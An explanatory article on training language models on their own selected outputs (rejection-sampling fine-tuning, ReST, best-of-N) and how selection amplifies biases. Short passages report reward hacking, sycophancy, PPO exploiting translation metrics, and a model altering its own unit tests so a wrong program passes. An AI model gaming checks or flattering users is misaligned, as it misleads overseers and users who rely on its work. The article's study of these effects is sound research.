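# Training Generative Models on Their Own Selected Outputs: How It Aligns Them and How It Reinforces Their Biases

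## What it means to train a model on its own best outputs

A generative model is a program that learns from many examples to produce text, images or other material. To train one on its own best outputs, developers sample many answers from it, keep those that pass a quality check, and train it further to make similar answers more likely. This is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because the developers reject the other answers. They use it to align language models, which means making them behave as people intend, and to improve them at mathematics and programming. The main risk is that the model learns everything in the kept answers, including features that nobody was selecting for.

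### One round, step by step

Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, describes the procedure in five steps: take a prompt, sample several answers from the current model, rank them, keep the best one or few, and fine-tune the model on the prompt paired with the kept answers. Suppose the prompt is "A shop sells pens in packs of four, at 2 dollars a pack. What do eight pens cost?" and the developer draws eight samples. Five end with the right figure, 4 dollars. Two multiply eight by 2 and give 16, and one stops at the price of a single pack. The selector is whatever decides which samples to keep, in this case a one-line test on the final number. It accepts five of the eight samples, so the pass rate is five in eight. In practice, the developer does this for thousands of prompts at once, fine-tunes on the pooled accepted samples,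 and repeats the process with the new model. Each pass of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning is called a round.

The five accepted samples may differ in quality. Suppose four count packs, while the fifth divides eight pens by 2 dollars and gets 4 by luck, and four of the five open with "Great question!" The test checks only the final number, so the nonsensical division and the greeting both enter the training set.

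Eight different answers can come from one model because a language model is a probability distribution. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 32,000. Given the text so far, it assigns every token a probability of coming next; the program draws one, appends it and repeats. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

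$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A sample is one draw from this distribution.

Sampling temperature sets how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The model computes a raw score $z$ for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to $\exp(z/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73 and 27 percent at a temperature of 1, 88 and 12 percent at 0.5, and 62 and 38 percent at 2. Near zero, the model always picks the top token, so a developer who samples eight answers gets the same one eight times and has nothing to select from. But when Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried higher temperatures with *STaR*, their method for teaching models to reason, they found that right answers with wrong reasoning became considerably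 more common, and that training on these answers produced worse models.

The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of a set of example answers. Such probabilities are tiny. If every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 were equally likely, Patel calculates, a nine-word sentence would have a probability of about $2.8 \times 10^{-41}$. Trainers therefore work with logarithms and minimise

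$$-\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

averaged over the examples. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Pretraining, the first and much larger stage of a model's education on general text, uses the same formula.

### Reward models, RLHF and KL divergence

No one-line test can tell a good letter of condolence from a bad one. For requests like that, developers often use a reward model, a second model that gives an answer a quality score. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better; training then fits the scores $R$ so that

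$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison, and an output that scores one point higher has a 73 percent chance of winning. These scores only roughly approximate human judgement. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, trained a reward model on a large set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and it matched the human choice in about 75 percent of validation cases. Some of the misses were probably close calls, but using a model with this accuracy to select outputs can still lead to many errors.

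Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the better-known use of a reward model. The model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, drawing new samples from the updated model as it goes. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a cruder way to pursue the same goal. It samples many answers from a frozen copy of the model, then gives each kept answer a weight of one and every other answer a weight of zero. Because the rejected answers carry no weight, the model learns what to do more of but not what to avoid, which Patel lists among the method's faults.

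Either way, a model under pressure to score well can drift a long way from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model and $p$ is the new one. The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. If the original model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the new model splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If nothing has changed, it is zero. RLHF commonly subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. Dong and colleagues offer the same penalty as an option, applied to each sample's score before ranking. They chose this form of divergence because it discourages the new model from giving answers that the original would almost never have given.

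### From self-training to post-training

The idea is much older than language models. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) traces it, under the name of self-training, to work by Scudder in 1965 and McLachlan in 1975. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes how a classifier learns from a few labelled examples, assigns labels to unlabelled ones, keeps the labels it is most confident in and retrains on the enlarged set. The selection matters because a classifier that accepted all its own labels at once would perform the same after retraining as before.

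In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) gave the loop a stronger source of examples and called the method expert iteration. Their program played Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A slow search through possible continuations found better moves than a neural network could pick without searching. The network learned to imitate those moves and then guided the next search. Search guided by the network beat the same search without guidance in 97 percent of games.

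With language models, sampling many answers and keeping the good ones can replace that search and takes less compute. STaR (2022) had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, and kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model failed, STaR gave it the right answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led there. After fine-tuning on the kept reasoning, the model scored 72.5 percent on a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 60.0 for the same model fine-tuned to answer directly and 73.0 for GPT-3, a model 30 times larger.

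In April 2023, RAFT replaced the answer key with a reward model and kept the best of several samples for each prompt. In August, *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) kept every translation that scored above a threshold, then raised the threshold in steps. Average reward on German-to-English translation rose from 70.9 after ordinary supervised training to 77.8 with one batch of samples and 83.1 with two. These figures overstate the improvement because the same reward model selected the training data and scored the results, but human raters also preferred ReST's translations to the supervised model's. In December, *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReST-EM, a variant for problems with a pass-or-fail check. The technique has since become routine in post-training, the work developers do on a model after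 pretraining. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) cites the use of rejection sampling and best-of-N selection (keeping the highest-scoring of N samples) in the pipelines of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5.

The method's appeal is mostly practical. Picking the best of several answers takes a person far less effort than writing a good one, and a test or reward model does most of the picking. Training needs only ordinary SFT code. PPO typically holds four models in memory at once (the one in training, a reference copy, the reward model and a "critic" that predicts rewards), whereas RAFT can load one at a time. Developers can also read the accepted samples before training on them, which Dong et al. and Gulcehre et al. both count as an advantage. The drawback is the amount of sampling. In Patel's example, generating ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts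 means a million generations for 100,000 training examples.

### Distillation and model collapse

Training on a stronger model's outputs, often called distillation, can use the same filter and SFT code as training on a model's own outputs. But a stronger model's answers can contain facts and methods that the weaker one would rarely produce, and they also carry the stronger model's habits. A model's own accepted samples come from what it could already produce, so any bias in them comes from the model itself, the prompts or the selector. Dong and colleagues distinguish RAFT in this way from RRHF, a contemporary method that pools answers from several sources.

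The term "model collapse" also causes confusion. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines it as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Early on, a model loses the rare cases in the original distribution (its tails). Later it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety. The worry was that future models may pretrain on web text that earlier models wrote.

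This kind of collapse can happen without any selection. An output with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 61 percent chance of never appearing in 500 samples, and a model trained only on those samples may never produce it again. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, with each generation trained on text from the one before. Performance fell, though only slightly when they kept a random tenth of the original data in each generation. They did not filter for quality, but they generated the text with beam search, which favours probable continuations, so the sampling was not quite neutral.

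The later paper *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirmed that collapse occurs when synthetic data replace the real data, but found that it does not occur when synthetic data accumulate alongside them. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), numerous studies agree that keeping the original data bounds the error. These results don't settle what happens under selection, where a filter removes some errors but also deliberately narrows the data. Patel uses "model collapse" for that narrowing too, so the term now covers two different processes.

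### What else the accepted samples carry

A trait is any feature an output can have or lack, such as the greeting in the pen example. A bias is a systematic tendency in a model's outputs that its trainers did not ask for. Selection can reinforce several kinds of bias, which need different remedies.

The oldest problem is that wrong answers can pass as right. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego et al., 2019) studied image classifiers that train on their own labels. Training on a mistaken label makes the classifier more confident in the mistake, which is then harder to correct. With 4,000 labelled images from a standard ten-class set, plain self-training left an error rate of 11.4 percent. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which reduces the classifier's confidence, lowered the error rate to 7.2 percent. Checking answers against a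 key does not remove the problem, because bad reasoning can still reach the correct answer. One STaR question asks where a small dog is likely to bark after a squirrel runs home, and the model wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". This passes the filter because "tree" is the correct answer, and one blind guess in five would pass too. *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that STaR's way of reinforcing correct answers often makes calibration much worse, so the model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right.

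Models pick up habits of style and opinion from the selector's preferences. If a reward model or human judge rates long answers higher, Patel notes, the model may end up giving overlong answers to everything. Zelikman and colleagues warn that STaR will amplify any bias that is "useful" for solving its dataset. They were encouraged that their model, when asked where a woman might store her sunglasses, answered "purse" with an explanation that never mentioned gender. This is weak evidence, because a model that reached "purse" through a stereotype would have passed the same test.

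Repeatedly keeping only the highest-scoring outputs reduces variety, but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Gulcehre and colleagues drew up to 200 translations per sentence from their ReST models and kept the highest-scoring one. Drawing more translations kept raising the reward, which would not have happened if the samples had become identical.

The most serious concern is misaligned behaviour, where the model acts against what its developers or users want. Examples include sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth, and reward hacking, which is scoring well on the training measure while failing at the task behind it. Gulcehre and colleagues noticed that PPO quickly learned to exploit two automatic translation metrics, which can raise scores while the translations get worse. Selection does not always make such faults worse. Africa and Mani, of the UK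 AI Security Institute, took models with deliberately implanted faults and applied seven kinds of training that reward a model for agreeing with itself, several of which select among its own samples. Reward hacking generally declined and sycophancy grew. They had predicted that faults that vary from sample to sample would tend to disappear, while faults that appear regardless of how one samples the model would become entrenched.

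## What maximising likelihood on selected samples does to the model

Fine-tuning on accepted samples moves a model towards one particular distribution, which a short formula describes. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ at the time of sampling, and let $a(x,y)$ be the chance that the selector keeps that answer. An answer reaches the training data only if the model produces it and the selector keeps it, so the accepted samples for a prompt follow

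$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $Z$ is also the pass rate. SFT then looks for the new model, $p_{\text{new}}$, that gives these samples the highest average log-probability. Its loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}) + H(q)$$

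The entropy $H(q)$ measures how spread out the accepted samples are, and training the new model does not change it. Minimising the loss therefore means minimising the KL divergence, which reaches zero when the new model reproduces $q$ exactly.

### Yes/no selectors

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 15 percent of its samples and by method B in 5 percent, and gets it wrong in the other 80 percent. A selector that keeps only the correct answers, and all of them, has a pass rate of 20 percent. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies the probability of each correct answer by five, so the target is 75 percent method A, 25 percent method B and no wrong answers. Method A remains three times as likely as method B. Any yes/no selector preserves the ratios between accepted answers, because it multiplies their probabilities by the same number, $1/Z$.

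The lucky division in the pen example therefore gets the same boost as each of the four sound answers. The selector's mistakes also go into the target. If it accepted one in twenty of the wrong answers in the A/B example, wrong answers would make up 17 percent of the accepted samples.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take the filtered distribution as the ideal target for training on checkable problems. Of all the distributions that contain only correct answers, it is the closest to the original model. For any such distribution $p'$,

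$$\mathrm{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(p' \,\|\, q) + \log\frac{1}{Z}$$

and the first term on the right vanishes only when $p' = q$. A model that is always right must therefore have moved at least $\log(1/Z)$ nats, which is 1.61 in the A/B example and 4.61 for a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts. Kruszewski and colleagues value this target because it keeps all the variety in the original model's correct answers. It keeps the imbalances too, so a good method that was rare among the correct answers stays rare.

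### Finite samples and easy prompts

Developers see only a few draws from $q$. With four samples, the chance that method B appears at least once is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19 percent. In 41 percent of cases, all four samples are wrong and the problem drops out of the round. Singh and colleagues drew 32 samples for each mathematics problem, which would produce method B at least once about 81 percent of the time.

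This loss is random, and on average the accepted samples still contain the two methods in a three-to-one ratio. If thousands of problems allow both methods, method B will therefore supply close to a quarter of the pooled data. Solutions that suit only one or two prompts are most at risk, because if they aren't sampled there, no other prompt can supply them. Such losses can add up over many rounds.

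Pooling samples across prompts, by contrast, consistently favours easy prompts. If we draw ten samples from a prompt with a 90 percent pass rate and ten from one with a 10 percent pass rate, we get, on average, nine training examples from the first and one from the second. The problem the model has nearly mastered therefore gets nine times the weight of the one it most needs to learn. The SFT loss does not correct this imbalance. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, in its analysis of SFT on demonstrations, that the loss gives every example the same coefficient whether or not the model has mastered it.

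Singh and colleagues dealt with the imbalance by keeping at most ten solutions per problem. At 32 samples each, the two prompts above would supply about 29 and 3 accepted samples, and the cap cuts this to 10 and 3. Another option is to average over each prompt's accepted samples before combining prompts, so that every solved prompt counts equally. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this changes the objective from the pass rate to its logarithm. Since

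$$\nabla \log Z = \frac{1}{Z}\nabla Z$$

the 10 percent prompt now gets ten times the weight that it would have if the objective were the plain pass rate, and the 90 percent prompt 1.1 times.

With a limited number of samples, hard prompts get less weight than that, because a prompt with no accepted samples contributes nothing. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains models on problems they pose to themselves, shows that the average contribution is multiplied by $1-(1-Z)^N$, the chance that at least one of $N$ samples passes. With ten samples, the weight on the 10 percent prompt falls from 10 to about 6.5. Drawing more samples therefore changes the training objective as well as reducing noise. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* turned this averaging into a training method and compared it with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each sample against others for the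 same prompt. On mathematics, its models needed up to 20 times fewer samples at test time than GRPO's to reach the same success rate. Both methods drew fresh samples throughout training, so the result supports the weighting but does not measure how much it would help ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

### Filtering and fitting as expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues derive the whole loop from expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way of fitting a statistical model when part of the data is hidden. Here the observed event is success, written $O=1$, and the hidden part is the answer that led to it. If $a(x,y)$ is the probability of success given answer $y$, the quantity to maximise is

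$$\log P(O=1 \mid x) = \log \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. For a yes/no selector this is the log of the pass rate. The sum runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it directly, but Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound that holds for any distribution $q$ over answers:

$$\log P(O=1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y \mid x)\log a(x,y) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

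EM raises the bound in two alternating steps. The E-step holds the model fixed and optimises $q$. The gap between the two sides of the bound is the KL divergence from $q$ to the filtered distribution $p_\theta a/Z$, so setting $q$ to that distribution closes the gap. Sampling and selecting carry out this step. The M-step holds $q$ fixed and updates the parameters. Only the last term of the bound depends on the parameters, so the M-step amounts to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$, which is SFT on the accepted samples.

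In the A/B example, the bound after the E-step is $\log 0.2$, or $-1.61$. A perfect M-step raises it to $\log 1$, or zero. The bound equals the log pass rate before the M-step and cannot exceed it afterwards, so a round of exact EM never lowers the log pass rate. This guarantee applies only to the average over the training prompts, and it assumes unlimited samples and a perfect fit. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, scores on the training problems kept rising from round to round, while scores on new programming problems fell after the first round.

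The derivation also shows how several older methods are related. Expert iteration does its tree search in the E-step. STaR takes only the model's most likely attempt at each problem. ReST runs several M-steps on one batch of samples, each with a stricter threshold for success.

### The first step matches reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with the same selector would maximise the expected reward, which for a yes/no selector is simply the pass rate. Its basic method is the policy gradient, which changes the parameters in the direction

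$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{new}}}\big[a(x,y)\,\nabla \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

SFT on the pooled accepted samples follows, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[a(x,y)\,\nabla \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The two expressions differ only in which model supplies the samples. Before the first update, $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p$ are the same model, so the directions are the same. After that, reinforcement learning samples from the updated model, while SFT keeps using samples from the old one, which become outdated. Singh and colleagues consider separating sampling from training a practical advantage because it makes very large models easier to handle.

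A toy model with three scores, one each for method A, method B and wrong answers, illustrates the consequences. Its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. On the first step, SFT changes the scores in proportion to 0.60, 0.20 and −0.80. The policy gradient changes them by 0.12, 0.04 and −0.16, the same direction at a fifth of the size. With many small steps, SFT reaches 75 percent A and 25 percent B, as the formula requires. The policy gradient widens A's lead at every step, because the model produces A more often and so reinforces it more. By the time the pass rate reaches 99 percent, A leads B by about 38 to 1, although the selector rewards them equally. SFT also changes the odds during training. A's lead rises to about five to one before falling back to three to one, so a developer who stops early may get less variety among correct answers than the target contains.

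The reinforcement learning objective does not penalise that outcome. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the objective depends on the total probability of correct answers, regardless of how it is divided among them. Kruszewski and colleagues make the related argument that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, q')$, where $q'$ is a softened version of the filtered distribution, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{new}})$. The divergence averages over whichever distribution comes first, so the fine-tuning version becomes large if the new model gives too little probability to any accepted answer. The reinforcement learning version becomes large if the model produces answers outside the target, but hardly changes if the model stops producing some of the answers inside it.

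This argument applies when a model can't match its target exactly, as real models can't, because an exact match would minimise both divergences. Kruszewski and colleagues tested it on theorem proving in Lean, using a method that can move gradually between the two divergences. Settings near the SFT end solved the most theorems given 256 attempts. Settings near the reinforcement learning end had the highest success rate on a single attempt, because a model that covers every accepted answer also leaves some probability on wrong ones.

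Evidence on how much stale samples harm training is less direct. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that, under idealised assumptions, training on a fixed set of human preferences and training on fresh samples scored by a reward model lead to the same result. Its experiments, however, showed a difference. In them, small models were trained to summarise text using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other. A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on fixed human-labelled pairs beat human-written summaries 49.7 percent of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. When the pairs were instead sampled from the starting model and ranked by a reward model, it won 56.1 percent of the time, with the same loss function and number of training steps. The paper's preferred explanation is that judging summaries is easier to learn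 than writing them, so the gain may come more from the reward model than from the freshness of the samples.

SFT gives rejected answers no weight, so they lose probability only because the accepted answers gain it. How much each wrong answer loses depends on how the network generalises, and one that closely resembles an accepted answer could even become more likely. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward, so that training on a rejected sample directly lowers its probability. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the baseline does not change the average gradient when the samples come from the current model, but does when they come from an earlier version.

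Le Roux and colleagues describe the trade-off in leaving out rejected answers. SFT on accepted samples is stable because its objective has an upper bound, reached when the model reproduces $q$. Giving stale rejected answers a negative weight removes this bound, since the log-probability of an answer can fall without limit, and training eventually ruins the model unless something restrains it. But discarding rejected answers wastes the computation that produced them, which is most of the computation on a hard problem. It also keeps the model close to the old distribution, so the developer must resample sooner.

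### A lower bound on the reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, put the relationship as an inequality. Write the pass rate of the new model as an average over the old model's samples, each weighted by how much more likely it has become:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\,a(x,y)\right]$$

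For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\!\left[\left(1 + \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)a(x,y)\right]$$

Only the average log-probability of the accepted samples on the right-hand side depends on the new model, so SFT maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact at the start and loosens as the model changes. In the A/B example, it begins at 0.2, the true pass rate. After a perfect round, every accepted answer is five times as likely and the true pass rate is 1, but the bound has risen only to $0.2 \times (1 + \log 5)$, or 0.52.

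Qin and Springenberg illustrate the problem with a choice between two levers. The left lever pays out half the time and the right one always does. A model that pulls each equally often, and then trains on its successful pulls, learns to pull the left lever one third of the time and the right two thirds. Its average reward rises from 3/4 to 5/6, but always pulling the right lever would earn 1. SFT goes no further because likelihood is highest when the model matches the proportions in its data, and the successful pulls contain one left for every two rights.

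Their remedy, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), multiplies each accepted sample's loss by the sample's probability under a recent copy of the model divided by its probability under the old one. As training makes the correct lever more likely, its examples gain weight, and the model ends up pulling it every time. The bound tightens as the copy approaches the current model. Each weight is a product of one ratio per token and can grow very large for long answers, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth the weights. They concede that the lever-pulling model collapsed onto a single action, which happened to be the correct one. In the A/B example, weights without clipping or smoothing would reproduce the policy gradient, including its growing preference for method A.

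In their main test, Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated solutions to hard questions. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, iw-SFT scored 66.7 percent and ordinary SFT on the same data scored 56.7, a difference of only three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 64.1 and 60.6 percent, and on MATH 500 there was almost no difference. The solutions came from Google's Gemini, so this was distillation. Qin and Springenberg had no access to Gemini's probabilities and used the starting model's instead, so the weights differed from those in the derivation.

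Later work supports reweighting in some settings and shows how it can go wrong. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) used iw-SFT as a baseline. iw-SFT trained much like the paper's own method, which limits how far each update can move the model, but ended with lower scores. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) analysed a similar method called dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which weights each example by its current probability. They proved that DFT gives a tighter bound than SFT whenever those probabilities differ, but also identified a feedback loop in which likely examples get more weight and so become even more likely. With 10,000 training examples, DFT averaged 27.8 percent on mathematics tests, against 16.7 for SFT. On medical questions it scored 29.2 percent, below the model's 31.4 before fine-tuning. Adding a KL penalty that held the model near its starting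 point raised the medical score to 42.0 and kept the gain in mathematics. These experiments used fixed demonstrations, so they do not show how strong the loop would be with a model's own samples.

### Reward-weighted regression and best-of-N

The same formula for $q$ covers selectors that give graded scores. Reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced for robot control in 2007, keeps every sample and weights it by the exponential of its reward $r$:

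$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that scores one point higher gets 2.7 times the weight. The reweighted distribution also maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $p$, which is the usual RLHF objective. One ideal round of reward-weighted regression would therefore reach the same optimum as RLHF with the same $\beta$, although it fits a fixed set of samples. The weights depend heavily on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward squares the weights.

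Dong and colleagues point out that RAFT avoids that dependence by using only the ranking. It keeps the best of $N$ answers to each prompt, so it targets the distribution of best-of-$N$ outputs. Singh and colleagues class this as another E-step. Because every prompt contributes one example, easy prompts no longer contribute more than hard ones, but a prompt with $N$ bad answers still contributes a bad example.

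Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution for the case where no two answers have the same reward. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of $N$ samples scores no higher than $y$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $F(y)^N$. Subtracting the cases where all $N$ score strictly lower leaves

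$$p_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

When each individual answer is very unlikely, as with long texts, the result is simpler. An answer whose score beats a fraction $u$ of the model's samples wins if the other $N-1$ all score lower, so $a = u^{N-1}$. One sample in $N$ wins, so $Z = 1/N$, and selection multiplies the answer's probability by $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winning answers. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ among winners,

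$$\mathrm{KL}(p_N \,\|\, p) \approx \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N = 16$, the formula gives about 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, though many earlier papers treated it as exact. The bound can be far above the true divergence when the model has few distinct answers. If there are only two, equally likely, and one scores higher, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the $N$ samples.

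The bound makes best-of-N more predictable than a yes/no filter. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely, whereas a filter makes a correct answer 100 times as likely if the model finds one only once in a hundred attempts. But best-of-N changes the odds among good answers. With $N = 16$, selection multiplies the probability of an answer at the 99th percentile of the model's scores by 13.8 and that of an answer at the 90th percentile by 3.3. One ideal round therefore makes the higher-scoring answer about four times as likely relative to the other as it was before, even though a reader might be happy with either and the scores might differ only because of length or a polite opening.

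## Selecting samples with an outside check

So far we have represented the selector only by $a(x,y)$, the chance that it keeps an answer. Real selectors check only part of an answer. An answer key checks the final result, a unit test runs a program on a few inputs, and a reward model or human judge rates an answer by how it reads.

### Answer keys and unit tests

Developers use an answer key or a unit test wherever they can, because running one takes almost no compute and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. But an answer key checks only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected one, so they don't show whether the code works on other inputs. Neither checks whether a person could follow the solution.

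ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues tested in 2023 on Google's PaLM 2 models, relied entirely on such checks. The training set had 7,500 competition math problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to every MATH problem and 64 to every APPS problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the answer key or its program passed the tests, and 0 otherwise.

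In each round, Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned the original pretrained model again, using the latest model only to generate samples. They did this to limit drift and overfitting. Compared with this approach, fine-tuning the latest model further, as the earlier ReST method does, gave similar results on APPS but substantially worse results on HumanEval, a programming test not used in training.

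Test accuracy on MATH improved by 5.94 points for the smaller PaLM 2-S and 6.34 for PaLM 2-L. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S*, a coding version of the small model, and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. The paper does not state the baseline for these four figures. Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions worked substantially better than fine-tuning on human-written ones, especially for PaLM 2-L.

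That comparison favoured the model's data, which included up to ten solutions per problem, while the human data had one. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a second test on about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once. They trained one model on a single human solution per problem and another on a single randomly chosen model solution. Training on the model's solutions still gave better results. They suggest this may be because these solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway. The test left out the remaining third of the problems, for which the model had no correct solution and a human one might have taught it the most.

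Most of the benefit came in the first round. On MATH, PaLM 2-L scored 41.0 percent after the second round and 41.9 after the third. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3, so sampling again from an improved model helped slightly more than drawing more samples from the original. On APPS, test scores fell after the first round, which Singh and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a problem set a third the size of MATH. But differences of a point may be noise. Training on 4,000 MATH problems gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, and the runs were not repeated to measure the variation because that would have cost too much.

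Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. The fine-tuned PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k than the original model at every $k$ that Singh and colleagues tried, though its lead was typically largest at $k=1$. If the method had only moved probability onto solutions that the model was already likely to produce, the original should have caught up as $k$ grew. A few rounds of training had therefore not reduced the model's ability to find solutions by repeated sampling. The fine-tuned model also scored higher when each model answered by majority vote over 64 samples, at 48.8 percent against 44.0. Performance improved the most on problems that the original solved in 25 to 75 percent of attempts.

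*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own generated data did not improve its coding and could even harm it. Meta then checked each generated program with a parser, a linter that looks for common coding faults, and unit tests, and showed the model any error messages so it could revise. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first and right after revision. The training set drew on roughly a million dialogues, all of which had passed every check.

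These tests were less independent than the ones in APPS because the model wrote them. When a program failed a test, the model could repair the program or change the test to match. A wrong program could therefore pass if its test contained the same misunderstanding.

Developers now apply the same filter to agents, which work through many steps and use tools such as search engines or code interpreters. *WHALE* (2026) uses a verifier that accepts or rejects each run as a whole. The loss covers only the tokens that the model wrote, since otherwise the model would also learn to imitate the output of its tools.

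On hard tasks, an agent may take many sound steps and still fail, so discarding every failed run also discards those steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a more selective one on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real software. Discarding the runs whose repair failed the tests improved the success rate by 2.4 percent. Keeping the failed runs, but giving no training weight to the steps a critic model marked as faulty, improved it by 3.7 percent, to 32.2 percent. The faulty steps stayed in the context, so the model could learn how to recover from them.

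### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The lucky division in the pen example is a false positive, a faulty sample that the selector accepts. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share $s$ of its attempts at a problem, and that an unsound attempt still reaches the right answer with probability $g$. The share of false positives among the accepted samples is then

$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s+(1-s)\,g}$$

On a multiple-choice question with five options, the chance $g$ of guessing the right answer is about one in five. If the model reasons soundly on a share $s$ of its attempts and $s$ is 90 percent, only about 2 percent of its accepted samples are false positives. If $s$ is 10 percent, 64 percent are. A problem that asks for a number is safer because a guess is rarely right. With $g$ at 1 percent and $s$ at 10 percent, false positives make up 8 percent of accepted samples. In both cases, hard problems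 have the highest share of false positives, and training also raises the probability of their accepted answers the most.

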